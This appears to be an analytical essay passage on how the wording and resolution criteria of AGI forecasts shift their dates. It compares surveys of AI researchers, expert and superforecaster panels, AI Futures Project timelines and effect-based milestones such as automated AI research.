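The largest known effect of wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50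 per cent chance by 2116.

A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job. The forecast date for jobs should then be no later than the date for tasks, yet in all three rounds of the survey (2016, 2022 and 2023) it was more than 60 years later. Both versions of the question excluded anything for which being human is an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, so this exclusion can't explain the gap.

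Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They point out that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about jobs had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Perhaps thinking of one job that is hard to automate reminded them that "all" includes the hardest jobs, whereas "every task" didn't bring specific hard cases to mind. Nobody has tested this explanation.

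The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until the probability reached 50 per cent, and the other half gave the probability for certain years. For the question about tasks, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's, although both groups used the same definition.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that people had quoted the result for tasks far more often than the result for jobs. He combined the two and got a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Part of the change from 2047 comes from his using the median respondent, where Grace and colleagues had averaged everyone's probabilities. Combining the answers prevents selective quotation but hides the inconsistency between them, which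 is their most informative feature. He recommends quoting a range of dates instead of a single year.

### A panel on non-physical work

A more recent survey leaves out physical tasks. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

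The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 75 per cent chance that it would happen by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 is only 40 per cent (half of 80), and a rough interpolation puts the date by which the chance reaches 50 per cent at about 2057.

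The word "every" also brings back the problem of the slowest condition, since one profession that is hard to automate would delay AGI. Strictly, the panellists were predicting when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could take longer than building it. A footnote to the same results describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which requires more skill across a narrower range of work.

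Such details can matter enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the institute on threats to human existence, in which a change in wording changed people's probability estimates by a factor of 750,000.

Excluding physical work from the definition should lead to earlier forecasts, but the experts' forecast of 2050 is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023 for all tasks, including physical ones. The two groups contained different people and answered in different years, so wording is only one influence on these dates.

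### Forecasts of automated AI research

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which are for much earlier dates. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

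| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | When people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Conversation, pronouns, an exam and a video game | September 2027 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, general | Conversation, exams, programming and a model car | April 2030 | December 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | October 2023 |
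| Grace and colleagues, jobs | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2116 | October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A panel agrees that AI beats most professionals in every non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if this century | April–May 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI could replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown | November 2026 |

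The 2027 and 2050 dates are compatible because the first concerns only AI research, while the second concerns every mainly non-physical profession. A company could also have an automated AI researcher in private long before a panel had a commercial product to judge. Someone could believe both dates if they thought AI research was unusually easy to automate and other jobs would follow slowly.

By contrast, the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to take over AI research later than surgery. The jobs they named as among the last to be automated fell most often in the category "Computer and Mathematical". Forecasters have therefore changed their minds about which job will take longest to automate. This matters a great deal to any definition that contains the word "all", because the slowest job determines when the definition is met.

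Lifland and colleagues also forecast something closer to the panel's AGI, an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Apart from the conditions on price and public availability, such a system would almost certainly meet the panel's standard, because beating the top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The dates can be compared because the harder milestone can't come first. The panel's experts gave their AGI only about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Wording explains little of this gap, so most of it must be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

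The panel answered six months earlier, and recent experience gives some reason to think its dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, while experts did somewhat better. But underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't show how wrong someone is about 2050. The AI Futures Project's date also depends heavily on one estimate, by the evaluation group METR, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though "not so far under".

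### Defining milestones by their effects

The superhuman AI researcher is one of several milestones defined by how AI changes the world. METR lists others, including $100 billion in profits, world economic growth of 10 per cent a year, and "transformative AI", which changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

Definitions of this kind are fair to non-human minds. If the methane engineer invented a process that halved the price of fertiliser, its work would show up in the economic statistics whether or not it could pass for a person. These definitions also measure what most people want to know about. A finance minister, for example, has much more use for a forecast of when tax revenue from salaries will start to collapse than for one of when a robot will assemble a toy Ferrari.

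But economic effects depend on more than ability. Profits fall when competitors cut their prices, so a more capable AI industry could earn less. Regulation, strikes or a shortage of electricity could hold back growth for years after the machines were ready. And by the time economists have measured growth of 10 per cent, it is too late to prepare for it.

Automated research would give earlier notice, because it happens inside the laboratories that build AI. METR (2025) reports that some people expect automated research to speed up AI enough to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. It ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out where the two groups differ. Only people who expect such a large speed-up can treat a forecast date for automated research as a date for economic upheaval.

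The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is hard to observe. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. No company is likely to face that choice, so forecasters need a measurable substitute. The project used the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up human programmers.

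Experts can also judge whether a vague milestone has been reached. Press reports had linked the $100 billion figure to a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under a revised agreement announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and part of the companies' revenue sharing depended on the verdict. The announcement did not specify a test. A panel can recognise an unfamiliar kind of intelligence not covered by any written criterion, but forecasters have to predict its members' opinions as well as the technology.

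### Clear questions and useful dates

Susan Schneider's warning about machines that surpass us without resembling us applies to anyone who plans by these dates. In the example with four conditions, a government that planned to act when AGI arrived would wait until year 8, although systems had been programming at a professional level since year 2. If the government was worried about software that attacks power stations, it would need to know when systems gain the first dangerous ability. Under this definition, the AGI date is instead when they gain the last required ability, which in this example is harmless.

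However, forecasters have a good reason to use odd criteria such as finishing a model car, because people can tell whether they have been met. People would still be arguing about "When will AI matter greatly?" long afterwards, so the question would have no clear resolution date and nobody could learn from the scores who had forecast well. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting "powerful AI" at all, but has to work out a meaning precise enough for events to prove the prediction wrong.

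Better forecasters would not remove the difficulty. Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but even a perfect answer to Barnett's question might only predict when a robot will build the car.

Much of the conflict disappears if forecasters publish a separate date for each condition. A robotics company could then use the date for the model car task, a software company could use the date for the programming problems, and a regulator could use the earliest date among the abilities that worry it. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the arrival of a capability from its effect on the physical world and from the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. However, separate dates require more questions, with fewer forecasters on each. They also can't cover an ability that nobody has thought to ask about, and a mind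 very different from ours is the most likely to have one.
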